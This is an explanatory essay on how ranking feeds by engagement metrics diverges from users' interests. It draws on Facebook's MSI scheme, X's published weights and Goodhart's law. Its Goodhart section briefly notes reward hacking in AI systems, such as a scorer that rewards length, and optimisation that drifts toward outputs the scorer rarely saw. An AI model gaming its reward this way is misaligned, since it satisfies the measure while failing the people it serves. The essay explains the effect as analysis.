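# Engagement metrics as proxies: how optimising them goes wrong and what platforms do about it

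## How a feed is ranked on engagement

Engagement metrics track which posts people on a social media platform like, comment on, share or click, and how long they spend looking. Facebook, X (formerly Twitter), TikTok and their competitors use these metrics to decide what each user sees in their feed, the scrolling list of posts that appears when they open the service. Facebook's feed was once in chronological order, but today the big platforms mostly put first the posts that a computer program predicts the user will react to.

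Engagement is the general word for the user actions a platform records, including time spent. Platforms rank on engagement because they can count actions such as comments but can't directly measure whether a post informed a reader or brought two friends closer together. A count used this way is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of a goal that is hard to measure. The intended goal is whatever they hope the metric stands for.

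How well engagement works as a proxy depends on whose goal it stands in for. A user may open Facebook to keep up with a sister abroad, while society has an interest in, for example, accurate news before an election. Engagement is a fairly close proxy for what the company's shareholders want. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin note in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that Meta, Facebook's parent company, has for years warned investors that its revenue may suffer if users engage less. It is much less clear how well engagement reflects what users or society want.

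### Gathering, predicting, weighting, sorting

Facebook described its ranking procedure in a January 2021 engineering article, *How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm*. News Feed was then the name of its main feed. The article's example is an invented user, Juan. His friend Saanvi has posted a video of her morning run, and his friend Wei has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel.

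When Juan opens the app, software first gathers the posts he could see. In 2021 these were posts his friends, groups and pages had shared since his last visit, older posts he had not seen, and a few he had seen that his friends had since started discussing. For the average user this came to more than 1,000 posts a day. A lightweight model narrows these to about 500, so that larger, slower models have fewer posts to process.

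Those larger models, which are neural networks, then estimate how likely Juan is to take each of several actions on each post, using features such as the type of post, its age and Juan's past dealings with its author. If he often interacts with Saanvi and has engaged more with videos than with photos, the models estimate that he is more likely to like her running video than the spaniel post. They estimate comments and shares separately, and the order of posts can differ between actions. For example, Juan might be more likely to like the running video but more likely to share an article about the Milky Way.

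So the program needs a rule for turning several estimates into one number. Facebook's rule is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on this post. Each w is a weight, the number of points the platform gives that action. The program sorts the posts by this ranking score, highest first, and then makes some adjustments, for instance to avoid showing several videos in a row.

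Weights can also be negative. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the code that X released in January 2026 predicts how likely a user is to mark a post "not interested", mute or block its author, or report it, and subtracts points for each. A post that seems likely to annoy someone therefore ranks lower in that person's feed. Facebook's 2021 article mentions no negative weights, but it describes separate "integrity" checks on every post before scoring starts.

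The probabilities in the formula are forecasts, while the weights are the company's judgement of what each action is worth, a distinction that Li and Gao (2026) draw about X in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. If the model gives a 10% chance of a like, engineers can check whether about one such user in ten likes the post. They can't check in the data whether a comment deserves thirty times the points of a like. Facebook said that it consulted surveys of users about which interactions they found meaningful. Adding the terms also lets likes substitute for comments at a fixed rate, so whatever the weights, a post that will draw few comments can make up for it with enough likes, and the other way round.

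Because the ranking multiplies each weight by the user's predicted chance of taking that action, the same weights can produce very different feeds for a habitual commenter and a silent reader. If Juan almost never comments, his predicted chance of commenting is close to zero for every post, so even a heavy weight on comments has little effect on his feed.

### Goal, metric and score

People often confuse the goal with the metric a company uses to judge success and with the score that orders the feed. This is understandable, because likes and comments are part of both the metric and the score.

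The score is a sum of predictions about one user and one post, which the program computes before that user has seen anything. The success metric counts what thousands or millions of users actually did over days or weeks. The goal is different from both. Facebook said in 2021 that its goal was to create long-term value for people, which no part of the system measures directly.

Platforms use A/B tests to see how a change in ranking affects their metrics. In an A/B test, a company gives a changed version of its product to randomly chosen users and compares their metrics with everyone else's. For example, Facebook's engineers might give comments more weight for one user in a hundred, then check after two weeks whether those users commented more, shared more or came back more often. Because the users were chosen at random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the change. If the success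 metric has gone up and nothing else the company cares about has gone down, the company releases the change to everyone.

Engineers can A/B test almost any part of the system, including how it gathers candidates for ranking. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), by two teams at TikTok, describes a new way to find candidate videos of one kind. In A/B tests against the old system, two successive launches raised engagement with that kind of video by 4.1484% and engagement in general by 0.0111%. The teams reported even the second gain as a significant improvement, which suggests how finely a platform of this size can measure engagement.

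In May 2018 a Facebook employee gave a presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", which Cameron and colleagues later published. The employee answered "Probably" and remarked that so many experiments and launches had demonstrated the value of ranking that colleagues took it on faith. Wherever Facebook switched ranking off, usage and engagement dropped at once. But the presentation also argued that ranking had made friendship on the site less meaningful and discouraged personal posts. Other employees disagreed in the comments, and usage data could not have settled the disagreement.

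Facebook could also reject a ranking change because it hurt the metric. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a Facebook team working on false and divisive content, briefed chief executive Mark Zuckerberg on several proposed ranking changes. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing one of them, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was the company's success metric at the time.

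Such a launch rule steers the feed even if the metric is not in the scoring formula. Engineers propose many changes, keep those that raise the metric, drop those that lower it, and repeat the process on the new version. After enough rounds, the feed will be very good at producing whatever the metric counts. Whether it also becomes better for users depends on how well the metric tracks what they want, which engineers cannot tell from tests that measure only the metric.

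### Facebook's 2018 metric

MSI stands for "meaningful social interactions". In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product managers would stop aiming to help people find relevant content and instead aim to help them interact with friends and family. His public reason was well-being. According to research he cited, passively consuming media, especially video, did people less good than interacting with one another. He presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected time spent on Facebook, and some measures of engagement, to fall.

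The company had a second reason, which it publicised less. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Wall Street Journal article, Hagey and Horwitz drew on internal memos and training videos to report that the company was worried about users posting and interacting less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, such as a paragraph and photo about the death of a dog, had been declining for years despite Facebook's attempts to stop it. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. They never established the cause, though they came to suspect that video and other professional material was crowding out posts by ordinary people.

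These reasons are compatible. In one training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then added that people will probably leave an app that is bad for them. But users' well-being and the company's hold on its audience are separate goals, and Facebook was now using one number as a proxy for both. It was also sacrificing less than it seemed to be, because it was giving up some time spent to get more comments, and both are forms of engagement.

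The metric gave one point for a like and five for a reaction (an emoji response such as a heart or an angry face), a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation. A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30, as did an RSVP to an event. Multipliers then raised or lowered the total according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Hagey and Horwitz describe these as the points by which Facebook measured its success, and they add that the company organised the News Feed to encourage as much of this interaction as possible. They do not say that the ranking formula used exactly the same numbers. Taking the points as ranking weights is therefore a simplification, but it shows what such a scheme does. Here are two invented posts, with the multipliers left out:

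| Action | Points | Post A: chance | Post A: score | Post B: chance | Post B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Reaction | 5 | 0% | 0 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.2% | 0.06 | 1.2% | 0.36 |
| Total | | | 0.16 | | 0.43 |

Post B ranks first in the feed, although a user is five times as likely to like post A. Post A would need a 37% chance of a like to tie with post B.

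The same figures show how the score affects the metric. If 1,000 people see each post and the predictions hold, post A collects 100 likes and two significant comments, for 160 points of MSI. Post B collects 20 likes, ten reactions and twelve significant comments, for 430 points. A feed that favours B will do better in an A/B test judged by MSI. B gets the same points whether its twelve commenters are congratulating the author or insulting each other. Facebook later planned to filter bullying and excessive comments out of the metric, according to the list of internal documents that Cameron and colleagues published. The list also includes a staff discussion of whether sticker comments should count for less.

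The change did roughly what Facebook intended. Tests in August 2018 showed that time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted, that comments were still falling, but more slowly, and that the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz take this from internal memos and give no percentages, so the size of the gains is unclear. Facebook watched daily use most closely, and by that measure MSI was a success, even as publishers and political parties complained to the company about the posts MSI rewarded.

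### X's formula in 2026

Facebook's 2021 article gives the form of the ranking formula but none of the weights. X has gone further. When it was still called Twitter it released part of its code, in March 2023, with weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. A predicted reply thus counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. X published a rebuilt system in January 2026 and then, on 13 August, added the working weights, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported on the Russian site SecurityLab. (The title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like".)

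X's procedure is similar to the one in Facebook's article, except in how it gathers posts. In 2021 Facebook chose among posts from people, groups and pages that Juan was already connected to. X gathers those too, but it also searches the rest of the platform for posts similar to what the user has recently engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. A user who follows nobody in particular can therefore still get a full feed. X makes its predictions with a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's chatbots, which it adapted from the language model Grok (X, 2026).

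The same weighted sum follows. JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, gives the fullest account of the August weights. A like is still worth 0.5, a reply is down to 5, copying a post's link is worth 20, and a report is worth −234. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004, so about two minutes of viewing match a like predicted with certainty. The weight on a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20 when the two people follow each other, which resembles Facebook's multipliers.

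JOPR explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one particular viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. The widespread claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which came from the figure for reports, is therefore wrong. Reports are also very rare, so their weight has to be large for such a tiny probability to make any difference.

Posts A and B show how the weights affect ranking. The published X weights don't include one for reactions, so this comparison leaves reactions out and treats a significant comment as a reply. Under the 2023 weights, B easily outscores A, by 0.172 to 0.077. Under the August 2026 weights, B leads narrowly, by 0.07 to 0.06. If there is also a one in ten thousand chance that the viewer reports B, its score under the 2026 weights falls by 0.023 and A ranks first.

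Close contests like this one are probably not typical. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 version of X's ranking, ran it in a simulation on posts from the 2024 US election, and swapped in the 2026 weights. The order of posts hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.995, where 1 means identical). Many posts that draw replies also draw likes, so they keep their places even when the reply weight falls from 13.5 to 5.

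X's program then adjusts the scores by rules that have little to do with predicted engagement, evidently because X does not trust the weighted sum alone to make a good feed. According to JOPR, it multiplies by 0.75 the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and of replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. The program can raise one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about fifteenth place. It also spreads out posts that are too similar.

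The weights also keep changing. Writing about the 2023 release, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted that platforms adjust their weights often and that Twitter had already altered its published file once. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI system, traces the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 through several steps to −55.72 late in the year. By then the weight on a like had risen to 0.708. Mick gives no figure for an ordinary reply, but if it was still worth 5, that increase alone would put post A ahead of post B.

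These accounts may not be fully reliable. JOPR and Mick are amateurs who read the code with AI help, and they disagree on how many predictions go into the sum (about 60 for JOPR, 31 for Mick, though Mick was reading a later version). Other sources support some of the main weights. Li and Gao also give a reply a weight of 5, and Antipov also puts copying a link at 40 times a like. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X has withheld the Grok-based software that predicts whether a post breaks its rules, on the ground that spammers would learn to get round it.

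In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's older repository, last updated in 2025, backwards from the finished feed. They found 13 points where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. The August release fills some gaps of that kind, especially weights, but no code release can let outsiders confirm that the code a company publishes is the code it runs.

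## Backstrom's argument that any optimisation gets exploited

Lars Backstrom was in charge of ranking Facebook's News Feed when the company switched to MSI. According to Business Insider, he had a doctorate in computer science from Cornell, joined Facebook in 2009 and took over News Feed ranking in August 2013. In 2021, when he was a vice president of engineering, the Wall Street Journal interviewed him for Hagey and Horwitz's September article. The article reported that Facebook's own researchers had found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reactions.

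Backstrom told the reporters that any algorithm a platform uses may end up promoting posts that some people object to or that harm them. "Like any optimization," he said, ranking would have "some ways that it gets exploited or taken advantage of". This was why Facebook had an integrity team, he added, whose job was to "track those down" and mitigate them "as efficiently as possible".

The article quotes only those two sentences from Backstrom's interview on this point, so the argument below is a reconstruction. It adds what he would need for his remark to work as a defence of engagement ranking.

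1. A platform must order its feed by some measurable rule.
2. Any such rule departs from the intended goal in some cases.
3. Someone or something will find those cases and use them.
4. A separate team can find them too, and can reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion is that the platform should respond to exploitation with integrity work and doesn't have to give up the optimisation. Premises 2 and 3 spell out Backstrom's first sentence, and premise 4 spells out his second. Premise 1 and the conclusion are additions.

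The conclusion depends on quantities that the first three premises do not specify. Suppose engagement ranking is worth 100 units to users, exploitation takes away 40, and the integrity team wins back 20, leaving users with 80. A simpler rule is worth 85 and loses 10 to exploitation, which leaves 75, so the platform should keep engagement ranking. If the team wins back only 10, users get 70 and the platform should switch. Premises 1 to 3 are true in both of these invented cases. An "acceptable" loss therefore has to mean acceptable compared with the best alternative rule, and Backstrom's two sentences do not include that comparison.

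### What "exploited" could mean

"Exploited" could mean three different things here, and an integrity team is much more useful against some of them than others.

Backstrom may have meant that outsiders exploit the ranking rule. For example, the owner of a Facebook page notices that comments count for far more than likes and starts writing posts to provoke comments. Because this behaviour is recognisable, a team at the platform can look for such pages and lower their ranking, while everyone else goes on posting as before.

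The ranking system can also promote bad content without anyone trying to cheat. If someone posts a sincere, furious complaint about a neighbour and the models correctly predict a long quarrel in the comments, the post goes to the top of the feed. Zuckerberg described a similar pattern in a 2018 note, quoted at length in *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). Wherever Facebook drew the line between permitted and forbidden content, people engaged more with posts that came close to it, even when they said afterwards that they didn't like them.

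Zuckerberg called this pattern natural, a description that Moehring and colleagues, a working group of academics and industry veterans, reject. Creators shape their posts to suit the ranking, so in the group's view the amount of borderline content at the top of people's feeds results from a design choice. An integrity team can demote such posts, lowering their scores without removing them, but the posts scored well because the formula rewards the reactions they get. The direct remedy is to change the formula, which was the job of Backstrom's own engineers.

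Finally, the company may leave the gap between metric and goal open because it gains from it. In April 2020, Stepanov proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook remove a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Facebook was already removing the boost for civic and health information, where early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change if it reduced engagement, though he may have believed that users benefited from the extra interaction. The integrity team had found a problem and a way to mitigate it, as Backstrom said it should, but it couldn't apply the remedy across the platform, and a more skilful team would have met the same refusal.

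This kind of conflict is hard to avoid on a platform that engineers have tuned for growth. Progressive Hub's *Understand integrity work in social media companies to make them change* compares this tuning, in which engineers keep whatever changes raise growth, to climbing a hill. Near the top, almost every step leads down, so a change made for some other reason will nearly always reduce growth.

Backstrom's phrase "taken advantage of" suggests gaming by outsiders, and his remedy suits that meaning best. His remark about objectionable content is broader and would also cover the furious neighbour. In the published interview, he doesn't address the case where the company itself prefers not to close the gap.

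### Chronological and random feeds

Facebook needs some way to choose among posts, and no human editor could do that for every user every day. In 2013 Backstrom told reporters that the median user could see about 1,500 stories a day, of which Facebook showed about 300, according to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*.

Backstrom spoke only of optimisations, but a rule for ordering posts doesn't have to be one. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, and it doesn't try to maximise anything. His argument rules out simple rules like this only if they also miss the goal sometimes and attract exploitation.

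A chronological feed sometimes misses the goal. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026), a simulation study, notes that newer messages can be expected to displace older ones regardless of their quality or relevance. One user of Mastodon, a social network that orders posts chronologically, says in *User-Controlled Algorithmic Feeds* that he would rather see one friend's only post of the week than another friend's hundredth.

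A chronological feed also gives people a reason to post too much. Every new post goes to the top, so an account that posts ten times as often gets roughly ten times as many places in its followers' feeds. Moehring and colleagues say that chronological feeds "naturally reward spam-like behavior". *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) fitted a model to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022 and found that an account's visibility grew less than proportionally with how much it posted. The paper assumes that visibility in a chronological feed grows in proportion to posting. If the finding and the assumption are both right, Twitter's ranking partly protected users from accounts that flood the feed.

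Posting at the right moment helps too. In 2016, when Twitter still used newest-first order by default, Zarezade, Upadhyay and colleagues (2016), in *RedQueen*, worked out the best times to post for someone who wants to stay near the top of a follower's feed. They let r be the number of posts by other people that have appeared above the user's latest one. Each new post by someone else raises r by one, and posting again resets it to zero. The user wants to keep r low without posting too often. With one follower, the best strategy is to post at random moments at the rate

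u = r × √(s/q)

where s is how much the user cares about visibility and q is how much each post costs them. A user with ten newer posts above theirs should therefore be twice as likely to post in the next minute as a user with five. On real Twitter data this strategy kept users' posts more visible than the best earlier method did. The strategy is harmless if one person uses it. If everyone did, they would all post more often just to keep their places.

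Physicists have deliberately exploited a time-ordered list, with surprisingly mild results. The paper repository arXiv emails its readers a daily list of new papers, roughly in the order it received them. In the period that Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied, a paper submitted just after the 4 p.m. deadline appeared at or near the top of the next day's list. Astrophysicists noticed this, and between 2002 and early 2007, arXiv received five times as many astrophysics papers from 4:00 to 4:10 p.m. as in any ten-minute period outside the half-hour after the deadline.

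These authors were mostly promoting good work. Papers that arrived in the first ten minutes after the deadline had a median of 20 later citations, against 9 for those that arrived more than half an hour after it. Part of the difference came from the position itself, because papers in the top three places by luck had a median of 12. But the early papers were also cited more than the lucky ones in the same positions, so readers who looked only at the top of the list probably saw better papers than if nobody had gamed it. People will therefore exploit a rule that involves neither engagement nor optimisation, but the exploitation may do little harm.

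A random feed is a harder case for premise 3. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which creators compete for a platform's recommendations. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality, which users like, and into tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. If the platform recommends whatever should get the most engagement, creators keep adding tricks until users are barely better off than if they had skipped the content. Creators don't use tricks if the platform instead picks at random among everything users would be willing to consume, because they don't benefit from them.

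Creators don't put much effort into quality under the lottery either, because once content is good enough to enter, improving it doesn't raise its chances of being picked. Users still do better under the lottery if they all tolerate tricks equally and if content that took no effort has some value to them. When users differ in their tolerance, either system can be better for them.

In this model, a random rule constantly misses the goal, but nobody exploits it. That result depends partly on assuming that each creator makes only one item. On a real platform, someone could post a hundred times to get a hundred chances of being picked. The platform could pick an account at random first and then one of its posts, but that would reward people for opening fake accounts. Premise 3 therefore probably holds in practice, although people would exploit the rule by flooding the feed instead of provoking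 readers. The model also shows that exploitation can make engagement ranking worse than no ranking at all, which Backstrom's argument doesn't rule out.

### What happened in web search

Search engines have the same problem as feeds, because they must order far more pages than anyone can read and can't directly measure which page a person needs. Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes (2024) trace how they have handled it in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*. Early engines such as AltaVista, which launched in 1995, appear to have ranked pages largely by how well their words matched the query. Site owners responded by stuffing their pages with popular search terms, sometimes in text visitors couldn't see, so a page could rank well for "cheap flights" even if it didn't offer any.

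Google responded in the late 1990s by relying mainly on links. Its PageRank algorithm scores a page by how many other pages link to it and how important those pages are, much as scientists judge a paper by its citations. Anyone can add words to their own page, but a link has to come from another page, which usually belongs to someone else. Spammers still found ways to manipulate Google, which early admirers had called "unspammable". Deepak P and colleagues cite recent complaints that the first results are now often sites designed to rank well and full of affiliate links and ads.

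This history supports premises 2 and 3. Deepak P and colleagues link it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. They expect similar trouble with any proxy for what searchers need.

But Google's example is a poor precedent for keeping a metric and relying on a team to deal with the gaming, because Google changed what it measured. People went on gaming the results, but typing extra words was no longer enough. Deepak P and colleagues cite advice to choose a proxy that is simple and hard to optimise for, ideally one that would-be cheats have little power to influence. Comments are a poor proxy by this standard, because a page owner can easily provoke them without writing fake ones.

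### Objections and replies

The history of search suggests an objection to Backstrom's argument. Even if exploitation is inevitable, its extent can vary enormously, so it is still worth making a ranking rule harder to exploit. The physicists who timed their submissions and the parties that learned to post attacks both exploited a ranking rule, but with very different consequences for readers.

A defender of Backstrom can reply that he only said "some ways", without claiming how many or how bad, and that giving up engagement ranking also has drawbacks. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that when Facebook and Instagram tried partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent over three months fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. This is a fair reply, but it turns the dispute into one about measured harms and benefits, which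 a general truth about optimisation can't settle. It also isn't clear how much of the lost time was a loss to users rather than to the company.

Another objection is that Backstrom's sentence plays down Facebook's responsibility by making exploitation sound like a side effect of any optimisation. Facebook chose to count comments and to give a significant comment thirty times the points of a like, and it could have chosen otherwise. The best defence is that nobody could have predicted the results. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire.

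That may well excuse the original decision in January 2018, but it is a much weaker excuse for keeping the weights afterwards. Surveys that summer found that many users thought the quality of their feeds had fallen, and in April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of posts reshared far beyond the author's friends and followers. From then on, the company was making a new decision each year it kept the metric, because it knew some of the ways people were exploiting it.

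The claim that any optimisation gets exploited may also be impossible to disprove. Finding an exploit confirms it, and if nobody finds one, its defenders can say that nobody has looked hard enough. A claim that fits every possible observation can't be evidence for one metric over another.

It makes most sense to treat Backstrom's claim as a working assumption, like a software engineer's belief that every large program has bugs. That belief is also nearly impossible to refute, but it is still a good reason to hire testers. The claim can also lead to narrower predictions that could fail, for example that people will submit more papers just after a deadline if early papers go to the top of the list. The useful predictions compare one rule with another, so they help a platform choose between metrics. Backstrom used the general claim for a different purpose, to explain why Facebook needed an integrity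 team.

### The exception for politics

Backstrom made an exception to his argument in the same interview. In August 2021, Facebook had announced that it was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight in ranking political posts. He said the company did this because it felt the downsides of relying on engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive categories such as politics. The article paraphrases his explanation rather than quoting it.

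This concession is in tension with the conclusion that a company needn't give up an optimisation because people exploit it. Facebook decided to weaken the optimisation for political content even though it had an integrity team working on that content. If the downsides can outweigh the benefits in one category, the company has to make the same comparison in the others.

The problem with engagement metrics may not have been limited to politics. Zuckerberg wrote in his 2018 note that people engaged more with borderline posts in almost every category of content. Politics also wasn't necessarily a small exception. It made up only about 3% of what people saw on Facebook, according to *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), but a small share of views can cause a large share of the harm.

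Facebook still optimised political posts. Stepanov, who had briefed Zuckerberg in 2020, and Gupta explain that the company gave more weight to other predictions, such as how likely a user was to give negative feedback on a post. It applied the reduced weight on comments and shares worldwide in July 2022. In April 2023 it said it was continuing to move away from engagement and towards surveys that asked users what they found informative or worth their time.

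Facebook reported that users in its tests of the new rule saw less content that they didn't find valuable. But a later Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Social Media Today, found that publishers Facebook itself rated as high quality lost more views than outlets users trusted less, and that complaints about misinformation rose. The rule was meant to reduce political quarrels, but it also reduced the reach of good reporting. We would expect a gap like this from premise 2.

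In January 2025, Meta changed its approach to political content again and announced the end of its third-party fact-checking programme. *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* argues that the changes to ranking were likely to matter most and that Meta had explained them least clearly, though most of the public debate was about fact-checking.

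## Why a proxy and its goal come apart under optimisation

Most people know Goodhart's law in the form that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law began as a remark about economic statistics in a 1975 article on British monetary policy, where the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that inflation follows the growth of the money supply. If it then steers the money supply to control inflation, the two may stop moving together.

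The popular version of Goodhart's law makes a stronger claim than the original because it drops Goodhart's "tend to". Neither version explains why the connection between a proxy and its goal breaks or how much damage follows, and Backstrom's argument depends on both of these points.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

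The regressional kind comes from ordinary error in the proxy. Suppose two posts are equally interesting to Juan's friends, but one contains an ambiguous sentence, and ten people comment to ask what it means. A feed that favours posts with many comments will favour interesting posts, but also posts that drew extra comments by accident. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of goal-directed systems, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which yields a tall team but not the best one.

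The extremal kind occurs when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which people first saw the proxy track the goal. Among posts with five to twenty comments, more comments may well mean a better conversation between friends. But a post with 2,000 comments is more likely to be an argument between strangers, and the pattern in ordinary posts is a poor guide to it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* notes that such failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. AI developers face the same problem when they train a system on an imperfect score. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation pushes the system towards kinds of output that were rare in the examples the scorer learned from.

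Causal failures happen when someone raises the metric in a way that bypasses the goal. If Facebook found that people who comment a lot feel closer to their friends, close friendship might be the cause of both. A bigger comment box and more reminders would then produce more comments but no more friendship, and this would look like a success in an A/B test that counted only comments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about written answers. If informative answers tend to be long, a scorer may learn to reward length, and choosing answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate a cruder version with a teacher who changes the grades. A platform would be doing this if it started counting automatic birthday greetings as comments.

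The adversarial kind requires another party with its own goals. Suppose a T-shirt seller learns that comments carry the most weight in ranking, and adds a provocative question to every post that links to its shop. T-shirt links are unrelated to good conversation across the platform as a whole, but they become common at the top of the feed because the seller attached provocative questions to them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the metric is the sum of the platform's goal and some other quantity, and the outside party raises that other quantity on items that serve its own goals.

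The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticises two of these categories. It argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second criticism seems historically right, since Goodhart was writing about control, not measurement error. But separating adversarial failures from the others still matters for Backstrom's argument, because an integrity team has nobody to look for when the ambiguous sentence rises to the top or when reminders produce empty comments.

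### A post that scores 4

Regressional error is easy to calculate. Suppose that each post has a true value V to the user, and that engagement measures this value with an error X:

M = V + X

Suppose V and X are independent, and each has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an average post has a true value of 0. What true value should we expect a post to have if it scores M = 4?

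The answer is 2. V and X have the same distribution and they add up to 4, so there is no reason to credit more of the total to one than to the other. In general,

expected V = M × (variance of V) / (variance of V + variance of X)

If the error had twice the standard deviation, its variance would be four times as large, and a post that scored 4 would have an expected true value of only 0.8.

So the metric overstates true value, most of all for the posts it ranks highest. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric. It is also fairly harmless, because a post that scores 4 still has a higher expected true value (2) than one that scores 3 (1.5). A platform that wants to please its users should therefore keep choosing the highest scores. In the example with equal spreads, this gives the platform 71% of the benefit it would get by selecting equally strictly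 on true value. Halving the scores corrects the overstatement and leaves the order of the feed unchanged.

The metric becomes less informative among the highest-scoring posts. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that as the cutoff score rises, the correlation between metric and goal among the items above it shrinks towards zero. They prove this for normal distributions, even when the metric's error depends on the goal. If the goal varies more than the error does, however, the average true value of those items keeps rising without limit, a case they call benign. The popular form of Goodhart's law is then correct, because the metric is no longer a good measure among top posts, but optimising it still helps.

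### Heavy-tailed error

The benign result depends on normal distributions, in which very large errors almost never happen. Extreme values are more common in online attention, where a few posts get thousands of times as many comments as a typical one. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

To illustrate the effect, suppose the example stays the same except that one post in 1,000 sets off a pile-on, in which crowds of strangers arrive to argue. The pile-on adds 10 to the post's score regardless of its true value. The table gives the average true value of the posts that score above a given level.

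| Posts scoring above | Average true value without pile-ons | Average true value with pile-ons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.04 |

Pile-ons are so rare that they hardly matter if the platform is only mildly selective. But they make up about 99% of posts that score above 6, and the average post in that group is barely better than one picked at random. These posts outscore the rest almost entirely because of error. A user with 1,000 candidate posts a day, roughly Facebook's figure in 2021, would have at least one pile-on among them on 63% of days, and a pile-on would almost always rank at the top on those days.

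The example simplifies a true heavy tail by making every pile-on the same size. A true heavy tail also includes rarer, larger pile-ons, so however high the platform sets the threshold, a post that passes it is more likely to owe its score to a huge pile-on than to huge merit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is heavy-tailed, independent of the true value, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the selected items end up no better than average as selection gets stricter. The selected items keep getting better if the error has a very light tail and the true value has no upper limit.

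El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several cases that differ in how the error, the difference between the proxy and the goal, is distributed. When the goal can only lie between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal improves for a while and then stays level under further optimisation. When the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, the goal improves at first and then drops sharply back to where it started. If the goal has a heavy tail too, the result depends on which tail is heavier. A metric might therefore remain useful despite some huge errors if a few posts, such as flood warnings, are worth a thousand ordinary ones.

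Optimising a metric can also push the goal below average if the error depends on the goal, as it probably does on a social network. If the nastiest posts draw the biggest pile-ons, selecting for pile-ons means selecting for nastiness. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example of this kind in which optimising the metric makes the goal worse without limit, even though the average error is zero at every level of the goal.

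They also offer a rough rule for how selective it is safe to be when the error is heavy-tailed. If the correlation between metric and goal is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The smallest safe fraction is about half with a correlation of 0.9 and about 14% with 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. In 2013 Facebook showed its median user about one in five of the available stories. Under this rule, that would require a correlation of about 0.98 between the ranking score and the ranking's goal, and it would be very surprising if predicted likes and comments tracked users' interests that closely.

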